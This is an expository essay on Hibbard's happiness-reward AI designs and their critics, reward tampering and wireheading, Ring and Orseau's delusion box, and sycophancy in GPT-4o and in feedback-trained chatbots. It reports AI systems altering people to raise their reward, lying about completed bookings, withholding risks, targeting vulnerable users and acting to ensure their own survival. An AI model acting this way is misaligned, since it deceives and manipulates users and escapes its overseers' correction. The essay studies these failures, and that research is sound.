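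### The argument that human values are complex

Several researchers at the Singularity Institute concluded that no simple target would be adequate. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in 50 years and demand a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it the Golem Genie. It is dangerous because it has the power to use methods nobody would expect and because it follows its instructions exactly, without the common sense a person would apply.

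Muehlhauser and Helm then test moral theories on the genie. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its single best moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. They infer from our dislike of these worlds that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. Like Nozick's argument, theirs depends on intuitions about very strange cases, so they look for firmer evidence in psychology.

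In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give some of the men the photograph they had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's smile, although the face he had picked was solemn. Studies of the brain point to another kind of complexity, since the brain seems to value an option partly by habit and partly by modelling its consequences, may add up separate values for its many properties, and judges it against a reference point that keeps shifting. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread or a feeling of cleanliness altered people's moral judgements, but this evidence is weaker, because researchers have often failed to replicate such findings.

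In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains why leaving values out is dangerous. He imagines that human psychology has 245 drives and that programmers copy ten of them into a machine. Even if they copied those ten well, the machine would disregard the other 235 wherever they conflicted with the ten. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty, like the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*.

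Hibbard has a good answer to this. Ruth's brain already combines the drives when she feels satisfied or dissatisfied with her life, so he doesn't need anyone to list them. Liberty and friendship would both count, in whatever proportion they matter to her. But her satisfaction can reflect only what she knows about and hasn't grown used to, so the letter she never saw doesn't affect it, even though it includes her liking for honesty in general.

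In the stub *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky sketches how people tend to defend such proposals. They start with a machine that maximises smiling faces, then retreat to pleasure, to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to a machine that does what we mean. Each step makes it harder to say that we need "just" build the machine to maximise this one thing. Hibbard's position changed in much the same way between 2001 and 2006.

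By 2012 Hibbard had given up on short descriptions. In an exchange of letters, Luke Muehlhauser raised the Golem Genie with him (Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*). Hibbard replied that maximising pleasure was not an accurate summary of human values, and that any other summary a person could write "would certainly be inaccurate" too. He compared the problem to language, where programs that learned from large amounts of real speech and text had done better than rules written by linguists, which had worked poorly. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that values are too complex to specify, since a machine may still be able to learn what is too complex to write down. His reply also counts against his earlier proposal, because "long-term life satisfaction" is a summary that a human wrote down.

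Muehlhauser answered that they didn't yet know what "human values" means, so they couldn't tell a machine to learn them. Hibbard thought that rough answers might be enough to avoid the worst outcomes, since nearly everyone's values rank human extinction close to the bottom. Muehlhauser pointed out that people would hate many other futures, including one that gives them everything they want except novelty.

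### What people would want if they knew more

The Singularity Institute's alternative was to have the machine work out what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but that his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

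Coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, applies this to humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, after growing up further together. The machine would model each person's mind in detail, estimate how their wishes would change under those conditions, and look for wishes that cohere across people. Three quantities tell it how far to trust the result:

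- **Spread** measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** measures how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't have one.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as on how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be too chaotic, the machine should shut down safely. He intended CEV only as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace with something else.

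Under CEV, the machine gives Ruth the letter because she would want it if she knew it existed. CEV thus corrects for ignorance, which Hibbard's target does not. It can also correct for habit, if a woman who has learned to be satisfied with little would want more once she had known something better. But the machine is then acting on the wishes of a Ruth who doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thought that no human should do this to a friend beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He also admitted that a selfish 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise the rest.

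### Hibbard's objections

In May 2003, Hibbard had attacked the institute's earlier guidelines on Friendly AI for relying on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so that a corporation could define them to suit itself. He also objected that only a superintelligence could work out the ideal they described, because it would have to know most people well enough to separate what is common to all human minds from what is peculiar to each. Until then, the young machine would need some value already in place in order to learn.

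Schoon replied that it would be safer to build a machine that understood why its values were good and could rebuild them if they were damaged. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values". A machine that compares two sets of values needs some standard for preferring one, and that standard is the value that really governs it. Yudkowsky, whom Hibbard quotes, replied that an immature machine shouldn't be acting in the real world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer told it. Hibbard agreed about limiting what a young machine can do, but noted that this one would have to meet a great many people to learn about them. He also feared obedience to the programmer, because the programmer would have an employer.

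In December 2005, after CEV had replaced the guidelines, Hibbard called it an improvement because it no longer depended on the undefined words, but he still thought it lacked a value to guide learning. His own work weakens this objection. With the 2004 design's reward for accurate predictions, a machine could learn what people want, and would want, without being rewarded for making them happy. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values by predicting text. But Hibbard is right that the machine needs a further value once it begins to act.

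Hibbard also argued that people's extrapolated wishes might never converge. Any prediction covers a range of possible futures, and there may be no single set of wishes that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this with his measure of spread and the safe shutdown. But if the machine shut down, someone else could still build one with fewer safeguards, so Hibbard thought the theory would then have no effect on the future.

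Hibbard also argued that CEV's extrapolation is a matter of intelligence rather than friendliness. Every intelligent machine predicts the future, he wrote, so a theory of safe AI need not give extrapolation a special place, and without it CEV is much like his own proposal. Both proposals favor giving Fred box B, which will make him happier, but they differ on Ruth's letter. Predicting how Ruth will feel is different from working out what she would choose if she knew what the machine knows. Hibbard's machine has no reason to act on what she would choose, even if it can work that out.

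Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky expected a machine to confuse smiles with drawings of smiles but relied on CEV to notice when humanity "screams". This is a little unfair, because CEV would use models of people's minds instead of their faces, though Yudkowsky doesn't explain how a machine would get them. Hibbard's last complaint about the goal itself was that CEV computes a "final" state for humanity, when history suggests that progress has no end. Yudkowsky had called CEV a starting procedure and expected it to be replaced, so the complaint mostly doesn't apply. Hibbard did identify a real difference, however. He wanted people and machines to keep influencing each other indefinitely, with living people's reactions correcting the machine, whereas CEV relies on a prediction of what people would say.

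### Whose happiness counts

Hibbard's 2001 design called for a machine that would love all humans and nothing else. It would look after a pet dog because the owner loves the dog, but it would give no weight to the welfare of a stray that nobody knew about.

On 26 May 2003, Hibbard gave three reasons for rejecting universal altruism, which people on the lists had proposed instead. A machine can learn to recognise a happy face from examples, but "universal altruism" exists only as words, which the machine can't understand until it has learned a great deal. He also suspected that universal altruism was impossible, like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, because interests conflict and no behaviour gives everyone what they want. His main reason was that a machine serving wider interests might decide against humanity, for instance by destroying humans because they are violent and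 xenophobic. He knew some people would think this right, but he wouldn't support any machine that could reach that conclusion.

By 2008 Hibbard no longer limited his proposal to human happiness. He now proposed that anyone or anything with much more than human intelligence must value the long-term life satisfaction of "all other intelligent minds". He was writing about a society in which some people had enhanced or uploaded their minds, and a rule covering only human happiness would have excluded some of them. But he didn't explain why the danger he had seen in 2003 no longer worried him.

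Part of the answer may be that his machines were supposed to want nothing for themselves. Suppose Ruth's satisfaction is 6, and each of two machines is as satisfied as the average of the other two minds. If x is a machine's satisfaction, then x = (6 + x)/2, which gives x = 6. The machines' satisfaction always equals Ruth's, so counting it changes nothing. This no longer holds once somebody builds a mind that enjoys something else, such as owning more memory. That mind's interests would compete with Ruth's, and it might take far fewer resources to satisfy.

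Hibbard thought about the machines' own happiness from the beginning. In his 2001 column, he recalled that Victor Frankenstein made a living creature and abandoned it to misery. He argued that a machine must not pursue its own happiness, because it might do so at our expense, and that people must therefore take responsibility for it. He took some comfort from the Dalai Lama's teaching that selflessness and compassion lead to happiness, which suggested that a machine built to love people might be happy anyway. In 2005 he went further, writing that such machines would not need happiness as a motive. They might imitate it to be pleasant company, but the fulfilment of serving humans well should be all they needed.

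A machine's contentment with serving is convenient for humans. But if the machine can suffer, its contentment is open to the same doubt as that of a person who has learned to expect little, and the machine's builders would have arranged it in advance. Nothing in the 2001 design enforces Hibbard's promise of responsibility either, since the reward counts only human happiness. CEV postpones the question. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He rejected giving every individual a separate say from the start, partly because a six-month-old infant might have no wish to grow into an adult.

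### Maternal instincts and care for sentient life

Two of the best-known researchers in AI have recently made proposals close to Hibbard's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for AI with maternal instincts at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026) reports that he doubts that technology companies' efforts to keep people dominant over AI will work. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

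Hibbard had also taken a mother's love as his model in 2001. He said how to build it, with a recogniser and a reward, whereas Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could do it. Maternal love is a better target than smiles, because a good mother cares about more than her child's present feelings and will take a screaming toddler to be vaccinated. But in doing so she overrules the child, which fits badly with Hibbard's argument from freedom, since he wanted to treat people as the best judges of their own interests. Human mothers eventually stop overruling their children because the children grow up, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

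Hinton repeated his case at a summit in New York in 2026, and cognitive scientists disputed it. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that in September Hinton said of present systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them. Hibbard proposed making well-being that goal.

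In October Hinton raised the harder problem of whether a protective drive would last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Hibbard had answered Schoon on this point in 2003. He accepted that a machine might design successors with slightly different values and that nobody could rule out a gradual drift. But he argued that a machine that values human happiness judges a new design by whether it will make people happy, so it has no motive to build one that ignores them. This is a good reason to expect the machine to try to protect its values, though it offers less protection against mistakes in the redesign.

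Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 building AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building AI that cares about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He argued that people feel for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might develop empathy in the same way.

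Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If 8 billion people shared the world with 800 billion sentient machines and each counted equally, humans would have about 1 per cent of the weight. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. Hibbard's 2003 warning about interests wider than human welfare applies directly to that criterion, and also to his own 2008 wording. Sutskever and Hibbard also disagree about where a machine's care for others would come from. Sutskever expects the machine to extend its concern for itself to others, whereas Hibbard wanted to build one with no concern for itself.

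## Changing people to raise the reward

Hibbard's machine can make Ruth more satisfied by improving her life, or by changing her with surgery, drugs or years of persuasion until she is completely satisfied with the life she already has. Changing her is a form of reward tampering, which is raising the reward by altering whatever produces or measures it, without achieving what the builders wanted the reward to represent. Critics warned Hibbard about this from 2003 on, and in 2012 he accepted that it was the error in his design.

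### Two routes to a higher score

Hibbard set out the problem mathematically in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Suppose the machine simulates a possible future, asks the simulated Ruth in that future to rate her recent life between 0 and 1, and does the same for everyone else. In slightly simplified notation, the future z then scores

U(z) = (1/N) · Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d,z</sub>(h<sub>d,z</sub>)

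- N is the number of people, and d stands for each of them in turn.
- h<sub>d,z</sub> is the life that person d leads in future z.
- u<sub>d,z</sub> is the standard by which person d, as they have become in that future, rates a life.

The future z appears twice in each person's term, so the machine can raise the score by changing either the person's life or the standard used to judge it. If it knows how to alter Ruth's brain so that almost anything pleases her, it can raise the score by doing so.

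| Ruth's life | Rating by Ruth as she is now | Rating by Ruth after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| As it is today | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| With a cured knee and more visits from her sister | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Alone in one room | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Improving her life raises her rating by 0.15, while altering her raises it by 0.35. After the alteration, the machine has very little reason to look after her, because curing her knee and providing the visits would raise her rating by only another 0.02, and moving her into one room would lower it by 0.01. The machine would therefore move her if her house could make somebody else slightly happier.

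In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) defined a measure of how much of a gain in reward comes from changing people. It takes the rating that people give events after an action and subtracts the rating that the same people, as they were before the action, would give those events. If the machine alters Ruth and puts her in the room, her rating rises from 0.60 to 0.94. By the standard she had before, being in the room rates only 0.10, a loss of 0.50, so the change in her standard adds 0.84. The original reward includes only the net gain of 0.34.

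Some changes of this kind are welcome. A doctor who treats Ruth's depression makes her easier to satisfy, and so does a friend who talks her out of envying her neighbours. Forbidding the machine to influence what people think of their lives would therefore rule out good advice too. Builders need some way to tell this kind of help from tampering, and a reward for satisfaction doesn't provide one because it treats both the same.

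A more accurate recogniser wouldn't prevent this, because Ruth is human and really is satisfied after the alteration. In the smiley-face dispute, by contrast, the machine gains reward because the recogniser mistakes something else for a happy human. A more accurate world model would help the machine find alterations that work. Because Hibbard gave unhappiness extra weight, altering the unhappiest people also raises the reward most. On the scale from −10 to 10, with unhappiness counted double, altering someone from −8 to 9 adds 25 to the total before averaging, while altering someone from 6 to 9 adds 3.

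The machine could also raise people's satisfaction without surgery, by lowering their expectations a little in every conversation. Hibbard's reward therefore gave it a motive for the mass manipulation he had warned of in 2002.

### When altered people retrain the recogniser

From 2004, Hibbard wanted the recogniser to keep learning from people what happiness looks like. This adds a feedback loop in which the machine alters some people, the recogniser learns from their new opinions about what a satisfied person is like, and the machine is rewarded by the new standard.

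In a hypothetical town of 100 people, the recogniser follows the majority's view of what makes a life satisfying, and it scores everyone's life at 6. The machine has a drug that leaves people blissful in bed all day. Nobody in the town would currently call that a satisfying life, so the recogniser would score it at 1, but people who have taken the drug think it deserves a 9. If the machine drugs 51 people, the average falls to 3.45 while the recogniser still follows the old view. After a year, say, the recogniser adopts the new majority's view, and the average rises to 7.53 and stays there, even if the other 49 people remain at 6.

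Whether the plan is worthwhile for the machine depends on how much weight it gives to future reward. Compared with leaving everyone alone, the plan loses 2.55 points in the first year and gains 1.53 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, the plan comes out about 1 point worse, and at 0.99 about 149 points better. The break-even point is 0.625. Hibbard wanted a high discount factor to stop the machine from pandering to people, but here it makes drugging them worthwhile.

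This plan would never raise the machine's reward if the recogniser were hard-wired, because the drugged people would score 1 forever. That doesn't make the 2001 design safe, because the machine would look for an alteration that its hard-wired recogniser scores highly. Surgery that froze people's faces in a contented smile might work.

Hibbard had good reason to want the machine to relearn, since people's values change and nobody would want a powerful machine to enforce the prejudices of a past century. In the 2015 paper, he describes the choice as a dilemma. If the machine updates to the values people hold just before each action, it keeps up with humanity's development but also has an incentive to modify people.

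### Early warnings and Hibbard's answers

Yudkowsky raised this objection on 29 May 2003, in the same message that introduced the mannequins. Before describing the mannequins, he wrote that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy Hibbard's reward. Hibbard replied with his comparison to a baby, whose simple feelings grow into a rich love for its mother.

The comparison leaves out how little power a baby has. A baby can't change its mother so that its crying never tires her, so it has to please her as she is. As it grows up, it learns more about what upsets her but still has little control over her. Hibbard's machine would learn what upsets Ruth and also how to change that. If it discovers that lack of freedom makes her unhappy, it can give her more freedom or make her stop minding the lack of it. The better its model of the world, the more ways it has to do either.

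Robin Lee Powell put the objection more bluntly on the SL4 list on 7 June 2006. Hibbard had just listed six conditions that he thought a fair critic should assume, including a recogniser as accurate as any human, and detailed models of what makes each person happy in the long term and of how people affect one another. Powell asked whether Hibbard had read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an all-powerful computer, and said that such a machine would find people's pleasure centres and simply leave them switched on.

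The idea has a basis in a 1954 experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner connected wires to the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to send current through the wires. Hibbard recounts that the rats preferred pressing the lever to eating. AI researchers have since used the word wireheading for a machine getting its reward by such a short cut. Unlike the rats, Powell's machine would stimulate people rather than itself, because its reward depends on their pleasure.

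Hibbard had already distinguished pleasure from long-term life satisfaction, and he referred Powell to his 2005 essay. Powell replied that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise the result as satisfaction, which they associate with an active life, love, work and good conversation. He added that the machine would share their understanding of satisfaction.

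This is a good answer to the objection about pleasure centres, since a recogniser that checked for friends and work would give a low score to somebody lying in bed with a wire in her head. It is a weaker answer to Powell's second suggestion, because the machine could make Ruth sociable, busy and fond of conversation, but also incapable of being dissatisfied with anything it did, and she would pass all of Hibbard's tests. Hibbard also wants the machine to keep relearning, which again lets altered people change the test.

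Hibbard also argued that Powell clearly wouldn't switch on anyone's pleasure centres permanently. He asked why a machine that recognised happiness and understood people as well as Powell did would do something that Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine's only goal was to make them happy. He added that no patch would make that goal sufficient.

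Powell has the stronger argument. Two people with the same knowledge can act differently because they value different things, but Hibbard treats the decision as though it followed from knowledge. Suppose both Powell and the machine predict that Ruth would refuse the operation today and be delighted with it next year. Powell would accept her refusal, but the machine would operate because decades of delight outweigh one day's distress. Hibbard pointed out that what people say can enter the machine's reward as a sign of how they feel, but that wouldn't prevent the operation, because Ruth would say afterward that she was happy.

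He ended by considering whether the machine might need more of the human social motives, such as gratitude, guilt and shame. He tentatively thought that its extreme sympathy and liking for people, developed through dealings with them, would produce a moral system in its model of the world, but he was open to adding other motives. A motive such as guilt might restrain the machine if builders could make that motive depend on people's consent, but the machine would then have more than one reward.

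### The admission of 2012

Hibbard withdrew the design in September 2012 in a note of about a page. He wrote that the column had mainly addressed the political problem of AI and had described a technical solution only informally. The design's error, he wrote, was that "the AI will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans", so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He said this also applied to the 2004 and 2008 versions, so he no longer thought relearning or a better definition of happiness was enough. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the point with a picture of a machine that first earns its reward by doing useful work for someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the reward continues whether or not the machine helps.

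The note ends with the smiley-face argument. Hibbard says he had already explained what was wrong with it, and that his admission of the "true error" makes the argument "now moot".

He is right in the narrow sense that nobody needs a second reason to reject a design its inventor has withdrawn, but admitting one fault doesn't refute the other. Better classification would stop the machine from filling a warehouse with mannequins, but even a perfect recogniser wouldn't stop it from operating on Ruth's brain. That would need a separate remedy, and a machine that couldn't alter anyone's brain could still make the mannequins.

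In the note, Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky's euphoride, Powell's pleasure centres or Durant Schoon's tiny robots that would alter everyone's brain chemistry, although he had answered all three. Those critics had mostly described bliss, which Hibbard thought he had excluded by rewarding life satisfaction. Hutter and Dewey argued from the structure of reinforcement learning, so their argument applies whatever the reward measures. This may be why it persuaded him when the earlier examples hadn't, though he doesn't explain his change of mind in the note.

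### The theory of reward maximisers

Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) presents AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. On the pages Hibbard cites, Hutter remarks that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by "psychologically manipulating" its human teachers or by threatening them. If there were no human to manipulate, for instance where the reward served the agent's survival, it might interfere with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably avoid this because it would be bad for its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. These remarks are informal, and Hutter didn't prove them.

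Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) generalizes the argument. A reinforcement learner's goal is to obtain reward. Its designers hope that the easiest way to obtain reward will be to do what they want, but the agent does not value doing what they want for its own sake and will stop when another way yields more reward. Safeguards make the other ways harder without changing the agent's goal.

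As an alternative, Dewey proposed value learners, agents that start out unsure which of several utility functions to maximise. The designers specify what counts as evidence for each function. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that Ruth values company and 30 per cent likely that she values quiet, the agent uses those weights when it plans her afternoon. This removes the reward signal as a target, but the designers still have to choose the evidence carefully. If they count Ruth's delight after an operation as evidence that she values such operations, the agent again has an incentive to alter her.

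Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that tampers with its own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through this box, which it can program to replace any observation with another. A reinforcement learner that receives its reward as part of what it observes can therefore set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

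They worked out when it would do so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would earn by honest work in a world that contains one. Trying to use the box is worth more than P per step, because it yields 1 if the box exists. Ignoring the box is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The first figure exceeds the second once

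P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.6 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure the box exists. One that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure. Good performance delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is nearly certain the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. The first seeks a goal defined by its observations, and uses the box to fake the observations it needs. The second tries to predict its observations, and uses the box to make them easy to predict. Only the third, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids relying on the box, because the box would hide the environment from it. Hibbard (2012) pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this motive is too specialised for most of the machines people want to build.

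The danger to others appears when the environment can rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can have the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so Ring and Orseau argue that it would behave like an agent whose only aim is survival. Their argument covers a simplified case, and they call their results "statements" supported by arguments, not theorems. If the argument holds more widely, it is awkward for Hibbard, who wanted a machine with no values in its own interest. Once his machine had made everyone permanently satisfied, its main remaining task would be to stop anyone from undoing this.

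Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, treat this sort of short circuit as an extreme case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law fits satisfaction well, because satisfaction is useful evidence about how people's lives are going as long as nobody is adjusting people to produce it.

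The delusion box differs from the problem Hibbard conceded because an agent with a delusion box deceives itself about the world. Hibbard had a remedy for that before he wrote his note. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, which a journal accepted in April 2012, he proposed calculating utility from the state of the world that the agent infers, instead of from its raw observations. A machine built that way gains nothing by feeding its cameras a film of Ruth laughing, because it infers that the film is fake. But if it alters Ruth so that she is satisfied, its world model correctly represents her as satisfied. Hibbard therefore also needed the machine to judge futures by the values of people it hasn't altered.

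### Systems trained on approval

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, but companies have trained chatbots on whether users like their answers. Chatbots trained this way often show sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them. The best-known case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main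 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem, partly because some of them measured the same thing as the reward. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it tracked sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

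OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Hibbard made much the same correction 20 years earlier, when he replaced signs of happiness with long-term life satisfaction. This correction should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it wouldn't remove the incentive he admitted in 2012, because a system can also increase long-term satisfaction by changing the user.

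One case doesn't separate the effect of user feedback from everything else in the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already isolated it in simulation. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its makers had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round they trained the chatbot towards replies with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones. They used four kinds of conversation:

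- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to do it.
- **Booking.** The tool for buying tickets failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk people out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
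- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found similar effects in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. The advice conversations come closest to Hibbard's error, because the chatbot gained approval by first changing what the user did and felt. Williams and colleagues concede this part of the set-up was unrealistic.

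They also tested a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and gave them bad advice and everyone else sensible advice. If 2 users in 100 reward encouragement to drink and 98 punish it, a chatbot that encourages everybody loses approval overall, but one that encourages only the 2 can please all 100. Averages over users would hardly show the harm, and the trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

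The obvious precautions worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the harmful advice. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, the chatbot then stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

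When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a machine's own account of whether it is changing people for their benefit.

More recent work shows how common the milder behaviour is, but its cause is still partly unclear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Across 11 models, replies did this 45 percentage points more often than human replies. When researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both sides they were right in 48 per cent of cases. The datasets of human preferences used in training also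 rewarded this behaviour. But one study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, while a later check on OpenAI's models did not. So approval may strengthen a habit that a model has already picked up from human writing.

Flattery can also change the person who receives it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, discusses reports of users who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Some said they were frightened or uncertain about what they were experiencing, but the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Relatives who read the conversations thought the users had come to treat everyday supportive phrases as evidence for their beliefs. These are individual reports, so they can't show how often this happens or whether the users would have become ill anyway.

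### Approval is not life satisfaction

A thumbs-up rates one reply, usually moments after the user reads it. Ruth might approve of a chatbot that says it has booked her flight, then be furious at the airport when she learns it hasn't. Hibbard's machine would count the missed flight and, with a high discount factor, everything that followed from it. His reward would therefore discourage most of the lies and much of the bad advice that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned. Their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When they rewarded the chatbot over as many as ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly, so their results provide little evidence about a machine that plans over decades.

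The chatbots also found their tactics by trial and error, as training strengthened the replies that users liked. Hibbard's machine would use a world model to predict what an operation or a campaign of persuasion would do before anyone had tried it, so its builders might never see the small early failures that warn the builders of a chatbot.

OpenAI withdrew its update within days because people who had used the model could still dislike it. If Hibbard's machine succeeded in altering people, they would also be satisfied with the alteration, so hardly anyone would ask for it to stop.

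## The revised design: judging outcomes by the values of unaltered people

Hibbard's revised design replaces the happiness reward with ratings from simulated copies of people alive today. The machine predicts where each plan would lead, shows the copies that future, and asks them to rate it. Planning an operation that would make someone delighted with everything wouldn't raise the plan's rating, because the copy doing the rating hasn't had the operation. Hibbard worked on this design from 2012 to 2015, and some of his fixes created new problems.

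### Working out the state of the world

The machine first has to learn what kind of world it is in. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard treats each possible world model as a computer program that can include random events. The machine picks the program that best explains everything it has done and observed:

q<sub>m</sub> = λ(h<sub>m</sub>) = argmax<sub>q</sub> P(h<sub>m</sub> | q) · ρ(q)

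- h<sub>m</sub> is the machine's history of actions and observations up to time m.
- q is a candidate program, and argmax picks the q that makes the expression largest. The function λ is Hibbard's name for this whole search, and q<sub>m</sub> is its result.
- P(h<sub>m</sub> | q) is the probability that q would have produced those observations in response to those actions.
- ρ(q) is the program's probability before any evidence. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* it is 4<sup>−|q|</sup>, where |q| is the program's length in bits.

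Suppose the machine has observed 1, 0, 1. One program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. Another program stores the list and gives it a probability of 1. Each extra bit in a program divides ρ(q) by four, so the first program scores higher if it is at least two bits shorter. This preference for short programs makes the machine less likely to memorise its past instead of finding a pattern that will continue.

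Hibbard uses the stored list to prove that the search must end. If the list program is n bits long, its score is 4<sup>−n</sup>, and every longer program scores less, so the machine only has to check programs of up to n bits. The proof is sound, but the search is still impractical. For n = 300 there are about 4 × 10<sup>90</sup> programs to check, more than the atoms in the observable universe, so any real machine would have to approximate.

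The machine then calculates utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q<sub>m</sub>) · u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Here z is a possible course of events inside the model, including events the machine can't see. P(z | h, q<sub>m</sub>) is its probability given the history h, and u<sub>q</sub>(h, z) is the score the builders' rule gives it. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he supposes they are resting and reasonably happy.

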